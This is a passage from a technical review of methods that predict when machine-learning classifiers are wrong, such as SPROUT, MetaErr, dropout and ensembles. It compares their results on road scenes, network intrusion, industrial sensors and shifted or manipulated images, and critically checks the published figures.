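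The correlations were often weak, though. On KITTI they ranged from −0.13 to −0.44, so uncertainty explained between 2 and 19 per cent of the variation in overlap in a linear fit (the square of the correlation). The strongest correlation, −0.78, came from a collection of car photographs with only one labelled car in each. In MetaDetect's test on KITTI, described earlier, a linear model explained 42 per cent or more of the variation in overlap using only the detector's own score. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different detectors and MetaDetect judged each box separately, but it suggests that 20 dropout runs can give less information than a score that the detector already computes in a single run.

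Averaging over the image also loses information. If nine boxes have an area of 100 square pixels and the tenth has 2,000, the average is 290, the same as if all ten had 290. A driver-assistance system would need to identify the tenth box as the doubtful one, particularly if it contains a pedestrian.

Missed objects are a more serious gap. On KITTI, between 84 and 91 per cent of the detectors' boxes were right, but YOLO found only 19 per cent of the labelled objects, SSD300 22 per cent and SSD512 36 per cent. In one image with seven labelled objects, YOLO found one. PURE measures the movement of boxes, so it can't assess an object that the detector never drew a box around. MetaDetect has the same limitation because it also starts from the boxes that the detector returns. Both methods can flag a detection that may be false, but not a pedestrian the detector missed.

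In PURE's results, uncertainty increased with the dropout rate, especially above 0.3, and Catak and colleagues recommended a low rate to avoid adding uncertainty artificially. Their correlations do not clearly support this recommendation. On the car photographs, raising the rate from 0.1 to 0.5 strengthened the correlation for YOLO from −0.50 to −0.78 but weakened it for SSD512 from −0.42 to −0.28, so no single rate seems to suit every detector.

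### One error predictor for many datasets

Engineers who want to monitor a new component may not have hundreds of labelled errors to train an error predictor on. Khokhar and colleagues therefore built SPROUT, which they train once on many datasets and then apply to others. This works because its second model takes only uncertainty measures as input. A confidence of 0.6 can be a warning sign whether the original data describe network traffic or hard disks.

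SPROUT has nine types of measure. Two are familiar, the base model's highest probability (subtracted from 1) and its entropy. Three compare the base model's label with labels from other classifiers, which may be a single strong classifier, a group of different ones, or a set of decision trees trained on different samples of the data. The remaining four are

- the share of input values that fall outside their usual range
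- the entropy of a separate, very simple classifier called naive Bayes
- the share of the most similar training examples to which the base model gives the same label
- the error of an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an input and reconstruct it, which tends to do badly on unfamiliar inputs.

For tabular data, Khokhar and colleagues trained nine kinds of classifier on each of 26 datasets. This produced more than 13 million rows of uncertainty measures, each labelled by whether the classifier's prediction was right or wrong. They used these rows to train a random forest with 30 trees to predict errors, tested it on five other datasets, and repeated the procedure with five different divisions of the data. For images, they trained the error-predicting model on three collections at a time and tested it on the fourth. The paper gives a total of 35 datasets, which matches its list of 31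 tabular datasets and four image collections, but its outline of the method mentions only 29 tabular datasets.

SPROUT's results on network traffic were sometimes excellent. On the SDN20 dataset, logistic regression mislabelled 22.63 per cent of the test examples. SPROUT withheld 22.64 per cent of the outputs, including every wrong one, which means it withheld only about one correct output for every 10,000 it checked.

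This result is probably less impressive than it looks, because SPROUT contains classifiers that are usually much better than logistic regression at this kind of task. One is XGBoost, a widely used program for gradient boosting. If XGBoost labels nearly every example correctly, disagreement with it will reveal nearly every error of a weaker model. But engineers could then use XGBoost as the base model and get the right label, rather than no label, for most of the withheld examples. The stronger evidence for SPROUT is that the error rate also fell well below its original level for every other classifier in the published comparison, including XGBoost.

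Another network-traffic dataset, UNSW-NB15, was harder. With a neural network called TabNet as the base model, SPROUT withheld about as many outputs as TabNet had got wrong, but many errors still got through. Because the two totals were about equal, SPROUT must have withheld about as many correct outputs as it missed errors.

Results on images also varied. AlexNet, an older image classifier, mislabelled 16.69 per cent of the pictures in Food-101, a collection of food photographs. SPROUT caught about 80 per cent of these errors, leaving 3.28 per cent of all pictures with undetected errors. SPROUT caught almost all the errors on CIFAR-10 with few rejections, but only a small share on pictures of flowers and facial expressions.

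SPROUT did worse with unsupervised classifiers, which learn from data without labels. Such classifiers matter for industrial plants, which may lack enough labelled records of faults or attacks. On data from a power plant's control system, SPROUT at least halved the error rate, but many errors remained. Khokhar and colleagues attribute the remaining errors partly to the comparison classifiers, which were less reliable because they also had to learn without labels.

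### How new the test datasets were

The forest had not trained on the test datasets, but Khokhar and colleagues trained the base model, the comparison classifiers and the autoencoder on one part of each dataset and tested on another. An engineer who downloads SPROUT's ready-made forest therefore still needs data from the new system, and the supervised version also needs labels for that data.

The test therefore supports the conclusion that if logistic regression is often wrong when it disagrees with XGBoost on hard-disk data, it may also be wrong when they disagree on network traffic. It provides little evidence about a water plant whose sensors drift after training, because both classifiers would have learned from the old readings and could easily make the same mistake on the new ones.

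Training and test data may also overlap. One of the five divisions used hard-disk records from 2020 for testing and the other 26 datasets for training, including a combined set of disk records from 2017 to 2020. The combined set has 132,155 rows, six fewer than the four yearly sets added together, so it probably contains nearly all the 2020 records. The forest would then have trained on measures computed from the same disks. This does not affect the results for SDN20, but it means the disk data are not a good test of reuse.

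### Predicting errors in network intrusion detection

*Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence for Robust Network Intrusion Detection* (Tran, Sander and colleagues, 2025) describes error predictors that take the base model's input as well as its uncertainty. In the base model, a neural network compresses up to 1,500 bytes of a network packet's contents into 12 numbers, and XGBoost uses these to label the packet as harmless or as one of several kinds of attack.

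They compared two metrics from the base model's output, the confidence margin and entropy, with three error predictors (which they call metamodels). Each error predictor received the 12 numbers along with some extra information:

- The "probabilities" version received the class probabilities, sorted from highest to lowest, and the margin.
- The "contributions" version received SHAP values, which estimate how much each of the 12 numbers contributed to the label.
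- The "usefulness" version received the sorted probabilities and a score for how useful each of the 12 numbers was to XGBoost overall.

The table shows results on two datasets, CIC-IDS-2017 and ACI-IoT-2023. ACI-IoT-2023 comes from a network of connected devices. The recall figures are for a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.

| Method | CIC-IDS-2017, AUROC | CIC-IDS-2017, recall | ACI-IoT-2023, AUROC | ACI-IoT-2023, recall |
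|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.895 | 40.1% | 0.911 | 52.9% |
| Entropy | 0.895 | 40.0% | 0.911 | 52.9% |
| Probabilities | 0.923 | 50.9% | 0.924 | 55.9% |
| Contributions | 0.925 | 53.6% | 0.924 | 55.9% |
| Usefulness | 0.923 | 51.6% | 0.926 | 58.8% |

On CIC-IDS-2017, a second model raised recall by 11 to 14 percentage points, although AUROC rose only slightly. The gain on ACI-IoT-2023 is less certain. The "probabilities" and "usefulness" versions had practically the same information, because the usefulness scores are the same for every packet and the margin can be calculated from the sorted probabilities. Yet their recall differed by 2.9 points, about as much as the 3-point difference between the margin and the "probabilities" version, so some of the apparent gain may be due to chance in training.

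Tran and colleagues also made errors more common than they would be in use, by keeping only five correct outputs for every wrong one. At that ratio, a recall of 53.6 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent would make about 68 per cent of the warnings right. In another experiment on CIC-IDS-2017, the base model mislabelled only 3.1 per cent of packets. At that error rate, the same recall and false-alarm rate would make about 26 per cent of the warnings right, compared with 20 per cent for the margin. The second model would still be better, but an analyst would have to dismiss about three false alarms for every error it caught.

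They then tested the error predictors on attacks left out of the training data. The base model has no correct label for such packets, so a useful monitor should flag them all. On CIC-IDS-2017, where the missing attacks were attempts to overload a server, the "contributions" version had a higher AUROC than the margin, 0.745 against 0.710. But at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, it caught only 14.5 per cent of the unknown attacks, while the margin caught 21.2 per cent. Its advantage in AUROC must have come from thresholds with higher false-alarm rates.

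On ACI-IoT-2023, with a different attack left out, the "contributions" version caught 59.0 per cent and the margin 43.5 per cent. Tran and colleagues conclude that the error predictors consistently do better than the simple metrics. Their results support this for ordinary errors, but for unknown attacks, which method does better depends on the dataset. On CIC-IDS-2017, the monitor with the highest recall on ordinary errors did worse than the margin on unknown attacks.

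### MetaErr and the problem of results that are too good

An error predictor can also work without any uncertainty metrics. In *MetaErr*, Totakura and Chakraborty (2026) trained a second image network to predict from a picture whether the base model would label it correctly. Training this network requires examples of the base model's right and wrong labels, but the trained network needs only the picture. A robot could therefore discard a difficult camera frame without running the base model.

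Totakura and Chakraborty trained weak base models so that there would be plenty of errors to predict. The models correctly labelled 64.08 per cent of test images on CIFAR-10, 23.16 per cent on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 19.55 per cent on SVHN, a collection of digits from house numbers. The researchers compared methods by sorting the test images from most to least trustworthy according to each method and measuring accuracy among the first 10 per cent, the first 20 per cent and so on.

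The table gives some of the results for CIFAR-10. The last row, which is not in the paper, shows the accuracy that would result if every correct label ranked as less uncertain than every wrong one. For example, if the model labels 64.08 per cent of all images correctly and the system accepts 80 per cent of all images, at most 64.08 / 80 = 80.1 per cent of the accepted labels can be right.

| Order of acceptance | Accept 10% | Accept 50% | Accept 70% | Accept 80% |
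|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 64.8% | 64.3% | 64.3% | 64.1% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 62.7% | 64.3% | 64.3% | 64.2% |
| Mutual information | 96.8% | 82.9% | 75.3% | 71.5% |
| Prediction confidence | 100% | 99.8% | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| MetaErr | 99.9% | 100.0% | 91.5% | 80.1% |
| MetaErr and confidence | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| Perfect order | 100% | 100% | 91.5% | 80.1% |

Prediction confidence from a single run did far better than Monte Carlo dropout, which was no better than a random order. The same happened on CIFAR-100 and SVHN. If these results are reliable, they are a strong argument against using computing time for dropout runs.

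However, some of the numbers cannot be right. In the last two columns, the combination of MetaErr and confidence has a higher accuracy than the perfect order. Accepting 80 per cent of the images with an accuracy of 81.1 per cent would require 64.9 per cent of all images to have correct labels, but only 64.08 per cent do. One of the competing methods also has an impossible result on CIFAR-100, where its accuracy with 80 per cent of the images accepted is 30.67 per cent and the highest possible value is 28.95 per cent.

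MetaErr alone stays within the limit, but it matches the perfect order almost exactly on all three datasets. That would mean it detected nearly every error of three weak classifiers using only the images. Confidence also comes suspiciously close to the perfect order on CIFAR-10. In Gogulapati's test on the same dataset, confidence had an AUROC of 0.923 for a much more accurate network, which is good but far from perfect. A likely explanation is a mistake in the evaluation, such as letting the test labels influence the order.

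The result for dropout is also odd. Mutual information normally comes from dropout runs, and it did much better than the row labelled "Monte Carlo dropout". If it came from dropout runs here too, those runs contained information about errors, and the problem may be how the other metric summarized them. In Lafage and colleagues' test on road scenes, dropout let the system keep only slightly fewer pixels than a plain network did. MetaErr's results agree with other studies that confidence is ahead, but they are poor evidence for how far.

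### Which metrics are most useful

Prediction confidence, the margin and entropy are hard to improve on for familiar data, given how little compute they need. *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (2022) notes that such metrics predict errors very well in practice, even though Monte Carlo dropout has a much better theoretical foundation. The choice among the three metrics makes little difference. In Tran and colleagues' tests on ordinary errors, the margin and entropy gave nearly the same results on both datasets.

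Adding dropout metrics often does little to improve error prediction, as in MetaDetect's tests on road scenes. Each dropout run uses part of the same trained network, so it tends to repeat the network's mistakes.

SPROUT relied heavily on classifiers of a different kind, which can make different mistakes. Khokhar and colleagues calculated how much each measure contributed to the second model's decisions. The table shows the totals for three groups of measures. Some columns do not add up to 100 because of rounding.

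| Measures | Tables, supervised | Tables, unsupervised | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement with other classifiers | 87% | 64% | 59% |
| Base model's confidence and entropy | 6% | 15% | 33% |
| All others | 6% | 21% | 9% |

For tables with labels, the most important measure was disagreement with a set of decision trees, at 29 per cent. For images, it was disagreement with a group of other image networks, at 48 per cent.

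These percentages do not show how much worse SPROUT would be without a measure. When two measures contain similar information, the second model may rely mostly on one, making the other look unimportant. Confidence tends to be low where other classifiers disagree, so confidence alone might have worked nearly as well on some datasets. Retraining SPROUT without the comparison classifiers would test this more directly. The percentages also depend on which base models were used, and several were much simpler than the classifiers that checked them.

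The value of a comparison classifier depends on how many errors it shares with the base model. Suppose both models choose between "normal" and "attack", each is wrong on 50 of 1,000 inputs, and the system flags every disagreement. If their errors are independent, they will both be wrong on two or three inputs on average, so the system will catch about 47 of the base model's errors, with about 47 false alarms. If they share 25 errors, it will catch 25, with 25 false alarms. If they share all 50, they will never disagree and the system will catch none, although the comparison classifier's accuracy is the same in all three cases.

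Recorded data are well suited to counting shared errors, which engineers can do before building anything more complicated. But the count applies only to conditions like those in the recording.

Comparison classifiers also take time. SPROUT made classification about four times slower for tables with labels and about five times slower for images and unsupervised classifiers. That would probably be fast enough for a water plant that records one set of values per second. A steering network has 0.2 seconds for each command, so if one run takes 0.05 seconds, a fivefold increase to 0.25 seconds would be too slow. Khokhar and colleagues suggest using only the measures that are quick to compute when time is short, though they acknowledge that this may catch fewer errors.

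A comparison classifier, like a learned boundary, is worth the extra work only if it catches enough of the errors that a simple threshold misses. Dropout should be held to the same standard, since its theoretical advantages have not reliably led to better warnings on familiar data.

### What happens after an alarm

Most of these studies treat each output as a separate case, but a machine produces its outputs one after another. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the water plant would have about 4,300 false alarms a day, whether they came one every 20 seconds or in a single 72-minute block during a cleaning routine. An operator could learn to expect the block but might switch off a monitor that interrupted every 20 seconds. Engineers can find out which pattern to expect by replaying the data in their original order instead of shuffling the rows.

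The timing of withheld outputs also matters. SPROUT withheld 22.64 per cent of logistic regression's outputs on SDN20. At that rate, a plant would have no label for a total of almost 14 minutes in every hour. Gaps of one or two seconds would hardly matter, because the water level changes slowly. But errors often cluster in unusual situations, so the longest gaps might well come during an attack, when the operator most needs the classifier.

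A recording also does not change in response to the error predictor. Suppose engineers replay camera images from a car that a person drove, and the error predictor flags a steering command just before a bend. In a real car, the system might brake, and the next images would show the road from a different position because the car had slowed. In the recording, the next image is the same whatever the system does. The engineers can count the alarm as correct, but they cannot tell whether it came early enough to keep the car on the road.

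Missed errors have a similar problem. The human driver kept to the middle of the lane, so the recording contains few images from near the edge. If the steering network turns slightly too far to the left, the next recorded image is still taken from the middle of the lane. On a real road, the mistake would move the car towards the edge, where the view is less like the training data and both the steering and the warnings may be less reliable.

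## Tests on deliberately shifted or manipulated data

Researchers can deliberately make test data less like the training data by blurring images, adding drift to a sensor's readings, or using data from a season missing from the training records. Because they still know the correct labels, they can check whether uncertainty rises where the base model makes errors.

Warnings can fail on shifted or manipulated data in two ways. In a ranking failure, wrong outputs no longer have higher uncertainty than correct ones. In a boundary failure, wrong outputs still have higher uncertainty, but the uncertainty values have changed, so the boundary the error predictor learned no longer separates the two well.

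Suppose an error predictor flags every output with an entropy above 0.5 nats. On ordinary days, the water plant's classifier has an entropy of about 0.2 for correct labels and 0.8 for wrong ones, so the threshold works well. If a shift raises these values to 0.6 and 1.0, the predictor flags everything, but a threshold of 0.8 would separate correct labels from wrong ones again. If the shift instead brings both values to 0.4, the predictor flags nothing, and no threshold could separate them.

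AUROC depends only on the order of the outputs, so it can reveal a ranking failure but not a boundary failure. Researchers can find a boundary failure only by setting the threshold on familiar data and applying it unchanged to the shifted data.

### Calibration under growing corruption

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) reports the first large comparison of this kind. The researchers trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They then distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each, which gave 80 shifted versions of each test set.

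Their main measure was the expected calibration error. It sorts outputs into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = sum over all groups of (share of outputs in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

For example, suppose 60 per cent of outputs have an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90, and the other 40 per cent have an average confidence of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.50. The error is then 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07, or 7 percentage points.

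The table shows the median and upper quartile over the shifted versions. Temperature scaling divides all class scores by a constant, which engineers choose so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out familiar data. Each ensemble had ten networks.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
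| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Deep ensemble | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Calibration got worse with stronger distortion for every method. Temperature scaling worked well on familiar images and mild distortions, but its advantage shrank as the distortions grew. Ensembles held up best. Plain networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or strong shift, so the ensembles' extra weights alone don't explain their advantage. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit.

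The methods ranked differently on other kinds of data. Ovadia and colleagues also predicted clicks on advertisements and simulated a shift by randomly replacing some input values. In that test, temperature scaling had a higher median error (11.3 points) than the plain network (9.7), and the ensemble was no better (10.0).

All methods performed poorly on inputs from classes that were missing from the training data. In a test on genetic sequences, classifiers trained on ten classes of bacteria received a mixture of these and 60 other classes. Even with the best method, fewer than 65 per cent of the outputs with a confidence of at least 0.9 were correct.

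Calibration error mostly measures the mismatch between confidence and accuracy that causes boundary failures. If outputs with a confidence of 0.9 used to be right 90 per cent of the time and are now right 70 per cent of the time, a threshold at 0.9 lets through more errors than its designers intended. But poor calibration need not change how the outputs rank by confidence, so an engineer cannot use calibration error to work out how many errors a warning system would catch.

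### Thresholds set on clean data

Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks*, studied "supervisors", which accept an output only if its uncertainty is below a threshold. They set each threshold on clean images so that the supervisor would reject a chosen share of the correct outputs, such as 1 or 10 per cent, and then applied the same threshold to corrupted images. The paper extends their earlier study, *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring*, with another type of network and a test of dropout rates.

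The clearest results are for handwritten digits, with prediction confidence as the metric and a threshold meant to give 10 per cent false alarms. The last two rows are approximate because they are calculated from accuracies and acceptance rates that the paper rounds to whole percentages.

| | Clean digits | Corrupted digits |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a supervisor | 97% | 76% |
| Share of outputs accepted | 88% | 49% |
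| Accuracy among accepted outputs | almost 100% | 96% |
| False-alarm rate | 9% | 38% |
| Recall | over 80% | 92% |

This is largely a boundary failure. The supervisor still caught most errors, unlike the error predictor in the earlier made-up example of a shift, but it also rejected more than a third of the correct outputs. A machine designed for occasional interruptions would have had to operate without half the outputs.

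The ranking had also become worse, so moving the threshold would have solved only part of the problem. With a threshold meant to give 1 per cent false alarms, the actual rate on corrupted digits was about 8 per cent, close to the 9 per cent in the table for clean digits. But recall at that rate was only about 50 per cent, compared with over 80 per cent on clean digits, and 15 per cent of the accepted outputs were wrong.

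On ImageNet, the average results for eight ready-made networks show why recall alone can mislead. At the 10 per cent threshold, recall rose from about 52 per cent on clean images to 73 per cent on corrupted ones, but the networks made so many more errors that the error rate among accepted outputs also rose, from 16 to 25 per cent. The other two tests, on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, provide little evidence about shift because the corruptions lowered the plain networks' accuracy by at most one percentage point.

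Weiss and Tonella ranked 15 combinations of network and metric by a score that rewards both high accuracy among accepted outputs and a high acceptance rate. Ensembles with the variation ratio had the best average rank, 2.8. Average ranks were 6.2 to 6.7 for plain networks and 6.1 to 7.3 for dropout networks, so the extra runs that dropout requires again brought no clear benefit. The dropout rate made little difference within reasonable limits, and rates of 0.2 to 0.3 generally worked well on both clean and corrupted images.

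Their first guideline is to use a supervisor, "as it is always effective". This is true in that accuracy among accepted outputs was never lower than without a supervisor, but the supervisor may still reject more outputs than the system can tolerate.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Newer benchmarks have moved from distorted photographs towards changes that engineers expect to meet. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, tested 12 methods on seven engineering datasets. Each method returns an interval that should contain the true value 95 per cent of the time. They compared three levels of shift:

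- With no shift, they split the data into training and test sets at random.
- With a soft shift, the test data lean towards one end of a physical variable, such as temperature, but still overlap with the training data.
- With a hard shift, the test data lie outside the training conditions. Examples are concrete older than any tested specimen, a power plant on days hotter than any on record, a new type of fault in jet engines, and an air-quality sensor that engineers calibrated before winter and used during it.

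With no shift, the intervals from conformal methods contained at least 94.6 per cent of the true values on every dataset. Under hard shift, the average share fell to between 40 and 75 per cent for the 11 methods that always return an interval. No method did consistently better than the others.

The benchmark also separates the two kinds of failure. Ensembles still ranked their errors correctly under hard shift, but their intervals were too narrow, which is a boundary failure. Methods based on decision trees could not rank their errors, because a tree treats every input beyond its last split the same way. Its interval is as wide for a 40-degree day as for a 50-degree day, however much larger the error becomes. Gaussian processes sometimes covered all the true values, but only with intervals twice as wide as the full range of the predicted quantity.

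The remaining method, a weighted form of conformal prediction, can abstain by giving no interval. Under hard shift it abstained on 85 per cent of the test points on average, and on 98 per cent in the five datasets where the test data lay completely outside the training range. Abstaining is reasonable when there is almost no relevant calibration data, but it leaves the machine without an answer nearly all the time. Even the few intervals the method gave were not safe to rely on. For old concrete, only 67 per cent of them contained the true strength.

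*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested large networks for images of the Earth's surface by discarding the 10 per cent of outputs with the lowest confidence and measuring how much accuracy improved. As corruption became more severe, the improvement fell to zero. For the most overconfident networks, discarding these outputs lowered accuracy, because they were right more often than the ones the system kept. Since the test always discards the same share, the failure lies in how confidence ranked the outputs, not in a misplaced threshold.

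*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) found a milder version of this on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The results fell further below those of a perfect ranking as the corruption got stronger.

The case for ensembles has become somewhat weaker since 2019. Lafage and colleagues trained a large modern image classifier three times and combined the three networks. When at most 5 per cent of accepted labels were allowed to be wrong, the ensemble could accept 67.6 per cent of ordinary ImageNet photographs and one network 64.2 per cent. The AUROC for recognizing images from unfamiliar classes that resemble the familiar ones was 0.788 with the ensemble and 0.780 without it. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, notes that much of the ensembles' apparent advantage comes from extra training, and recommends comparing methods that use equal amounts of computation.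 It also repeats one of Ovadia and colleagues' main conclusions, that good calibration on familiar data only weakly predicts behaviour under shift.

### Faulty sensors and new climates

Yong, Fathy and Brintrup's *Bayesian Autoencoders for Drift Detection in Industrial Environments* studies a problem much like that of the ageing level sensor in the water plant. The data come from a hydraulic test rig with 17 sensors for pressure, flow, temperature, power and vibration. Yong and colleagues trained ten autoencoders on cycles in which the rig's cooler was healthy. They then altered the readings of one sensor at a time, adding either noise or a constant offset of 5 to 25 per cent of the sensor's average value.

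They tracked three quantities: the reconstruction error, the disagreement among the ten autoencoders (epistemic uncertainty), and the noise level that the autoencoders predicted (aleatoric uncertainty). As the offset grew, the reconstruction error rose steeply, while the disagreement rose only roughly in proportion to the offset. Added noise also affected the disagreement less than the reconstruction error. Surprisingly, the predicted noise level did not rise when the sensor became noisier.

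By contrast, both kinds of uncertainty increased sharply when the cooler itself was close to failure. Yong and colleagues suggest that combining the three quantities could help operators distinguish a faulty sensor from a real change in the machine.

The result suggests that relying on disagreement alone to predict errors is risky, because a sensor could drift a long way before the disagreement became large enough to trigger an alarm. Reconstruction error, one of SPROUT's nine types of measure, would probably respond sooner. The experiment does not show how many errors either quantity would catch, because autoencoders reconstruct readings rather than return labels that can be right or wrong.

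*Shifts* (Malinin, Band and colleagues, 2021) is a collection of data with changes that actually occurred. It contains machine translations, recordings from self-driving cars for predicting how vehicles will move, and ten million weather records from the internet company Yandex. The weather models had to predict air temperature and type of precipitation. Malinin and colleagues trained them on records from tropical, dry and mild climates between September and early April, and took the shifted test set from snowy and polar climates between mid-May and early July.

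The weather tests used ensembles of ten gradient-boosting models instead of neural networks. On the shifted records, accuracy for precipitation fell from 68.2 to 46.7 per cent, and the typical temperature error rose from 1.5 to 2.4 degrees.

Ensembles helped mainly by ranking errors better. On a test set that mixed familiar and shifted records, the ensemble's average squared temperature error was about 14 per cent lower than a single model's. Malinin and colleagues then replaced predictions with the true values, starting with the most uncertain predictions, and averaged the error remaining at each stage. This average was 42 per cent lower for the ensemble. A forecaster who could check only some of the predictions would therefore gain more from the ensemble than the 14 per cent reduction suggests.

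The best metric depended on what it was used for. The table gives results for precipitation on the mixed test set. The first column of figures shows how well each metric picks out correct predictions, averaged over all possible thresholds, and the second shows how well it separates shifted records from familiar ones.

| Metric | Picking out correct predictions (%) | Detecting shifted records (AUROC) |
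|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 58.2 | 0.662 |
| Predictive entropy | 57.9 | 0.668 |
| Mutual information | 57.0 | 0.834 |

Mutual information detected the new climates far better than the other metrics but was slightly worse than them at identifying correct predictions, so an engineer who chose a metric for detecting shift would not have picked the best one for catching errors.

### Unfamiliar inputs are not the same as wrong outputs

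Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that researchers often test monitors on the wrong task. Many studies measure how well a monitor recognizes inputs unlike the training data, but safety depends on whether it recognizes inputs that the base model gets wrong. The model may handle an unfamiliar input correctly, which makes flagging it a false alarm, and it may fail on an ordinary input that a detector of unfamiliar inputs will let through.

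The point at which images become "unfamiliar" is often unclear. When Guérin and colleagues gradually brightened CIFAR-10 images, the classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7 per cent on the originals to 80.4, 55.2 and 37.9 per cent at brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4. Someone has to choose the factor at which the images stop counting as familiar, whereas the classifier's errors can be identified by comparing its labels with the correct ones.

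Their figures are enough to calculate how well a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would catch errors. Suppose it receives 1,000 original and 1,000 brightened images and flags exactly the brightened ones.

| Brightness factor | Errors in all 2,000 images | Recall | Precision | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 259 | 76% | 20% | 46% |
| 3 | 511 | 88% | 45% | 37% |
| 4 | 684 | 91% | 62% | 29% |

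The detector identifies brightened images with an AUROC of 1, but at a brightness factor of 2, four out of five of its warnings are false alarms, and it misses a quarter of the base model's errors. It comes closer to being a useful error predictor only when the shift makes most of the base model's outputs wrong.

Guérin and colleagues tested six monitors on 27 sets of unfamiliar images, using two networks for each set. The sets covered new classes, changes in image quality and manipulated images. They conclude that very good results at detecting unfamiliar images can give a false impression of safety, and that such tests do not show which monitor best detects the networks' errors. They also found that monitors improved when trained without the examples that the network mislabelled. Otherwise, the monitors learn to treat some inputs that cause errors as normal.

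*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with cameras that guide aircraft to a runway, also treats detecting wrong outputs and detecting unfamiliar inputs as separate tasks. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) points out that an image may look valid and produce a confident answer even when the network has not detected the features it needs for the task. It proposes checking for those features in the network's inner layers and discarding the answer if they are absent. This check could catch some confident errors that would not be apparent from the image or the output.

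### Manipulated inputs

An attacker can alter an input slightly so that the base model returns a wrong label. For four networks, Zhang and colleagues compared 9,000 correctly labelled images with 9,000 manipulated images from each of four known attack methods. The manipulated images mostly had a low confidence margin and a high variation ratio. For one CIFAR-10 network, the average margin was 0.95 for the correctly labelled images and below 0.09 for each attack. The average variation ratio for the original prediction (VRO) was 0.05 for the correctly labelled images and at least 0.68 for each attack.

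The margin separated manipulated from ordinary images with an AUROC above 0.99 in 13 of the 16 combinations of network and attack. The lowest value was 0.79, for one attack on an ImageNet network. VRO did better than the ordinary variation ratio in all 16 combinations, which supports comparing the dropout runs with the label the system is about to use.

However, these scores partly reflect the choice of attacks. Zhang and colleagues also collected wrongly labelled images from two software-testing tools. For the same CIFAR-10 network, these images had average margins between 0.38 and 0.61, much closer to those of ordinary images.

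Their search for images that break this pattern succeeded for every network, though it found only one confident error for the digit classifier. For the CIFAR-10 network they assembled 615 unusual images, of which 371 had wrong labels and 244 had correct ones. One existing defence, which measures how easily a label changes, had correctly classified 97.5 per cent of the common images as manipulated or harmless, but it did so for only 5.5 per cent of the unusual ones. That is about 34 images, so even if all of them were manipulated, the defence caught only about 9 per cent of the 371 wrong labels. The paper's introduction wrongly presents the 97.5 and 5.5 per cent figures as rates of getting past the defence.

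Performance fell less for defences that depend less on uncertainty. One that compares the outputs for an image and a simplified copy of it fell from 90.5 to 66.3 per cent.

Low uncertainty is therefore not evidence that an input has not been tampered with. This matters for plants such as SWaT, where attackers could alter the sensor readings that the classifier receives. An error predictor may score very well on every attack its designers tested and still miss most of the wrong labels caused by a different attack.

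### Which remedies work

The most direct remedy for a boundary failure is to label some outputs after the shift and move the threshold until the false-alarm rate is acceptable again. This does not take many labels. With 400 correct outputs, an estimated false-alarm rate of 5 per cent has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. Retraining the whole error predictor takes more labels, because it also needs enough new errors to learn from.

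New labels cannot restore an uncertainty ranking that the shift has damaged. At a false-alarm rate of about 8 per cent, an engineer would catch only half the errors on Weiss and Tonella's corrupted digits, wherever the labels came from. Temperature scaling cannot restore the ranking either, as Rabanser and Papernot confirmed in tests on CIFAR-100, but ensembles did improve it.

Labels from the training conditions are a poor substitute for labels from the new conditions. Lawal and colleagues tuned every method on data from the training conditions, as an engineer would have to do before putting a system into use. Improvements on those data predicted improvements under soft shift but had almost no relationship with improvements under hard shift (a rank correlation of 0.04).

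Training on corrupted or manipulated data helps if the new data resemble the training examples. Zhang and colleagues tested a defence that is very similar to an error predictor: a small classifier trained to recognize manipulated images from the base model's final scores. For the CIFAR-10 network, it correctly classified 94.4 per cent of the common images but only 25.5 per cent of the unusual ones. The second result is worse than random guessing because the unusual images reversed the pattern the classifier had learned. Engineers can add fog, noise and sensor drift to the training data, but Malinin and colleagues assume that nobody can collect enough data to cover every situation.

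A third remedy is to measure how far an input lies from the training data. *Detecting OODs as datapoints with High Uncertainty* (Kaur, Jha and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with three groups of artificial points. A distance measure detected only the group far from the training data, while confidence detected only points near the class boundary. Kaur, Jha and colleagues therefore combined several measures of both kinds using logistic regression.

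For one CIFAR-10 network, they tested this on pictures of the sea, roads, bees and butterflies, which resemble the familiar classes of ships, cars and birds. With 5 per cent false alarms on familiar images, confidence alone and one distance measure alone each detected 38 per cent of the unfamiliar ones, while the combination detected 51 per cent. For another type of network, the combination did slightly worse than confidence alone, detecting 32 per cent against 34 per cent. The logistic regression also had to be trained on some unfamiliar examples, although manipulated images worked about as well as real ones.

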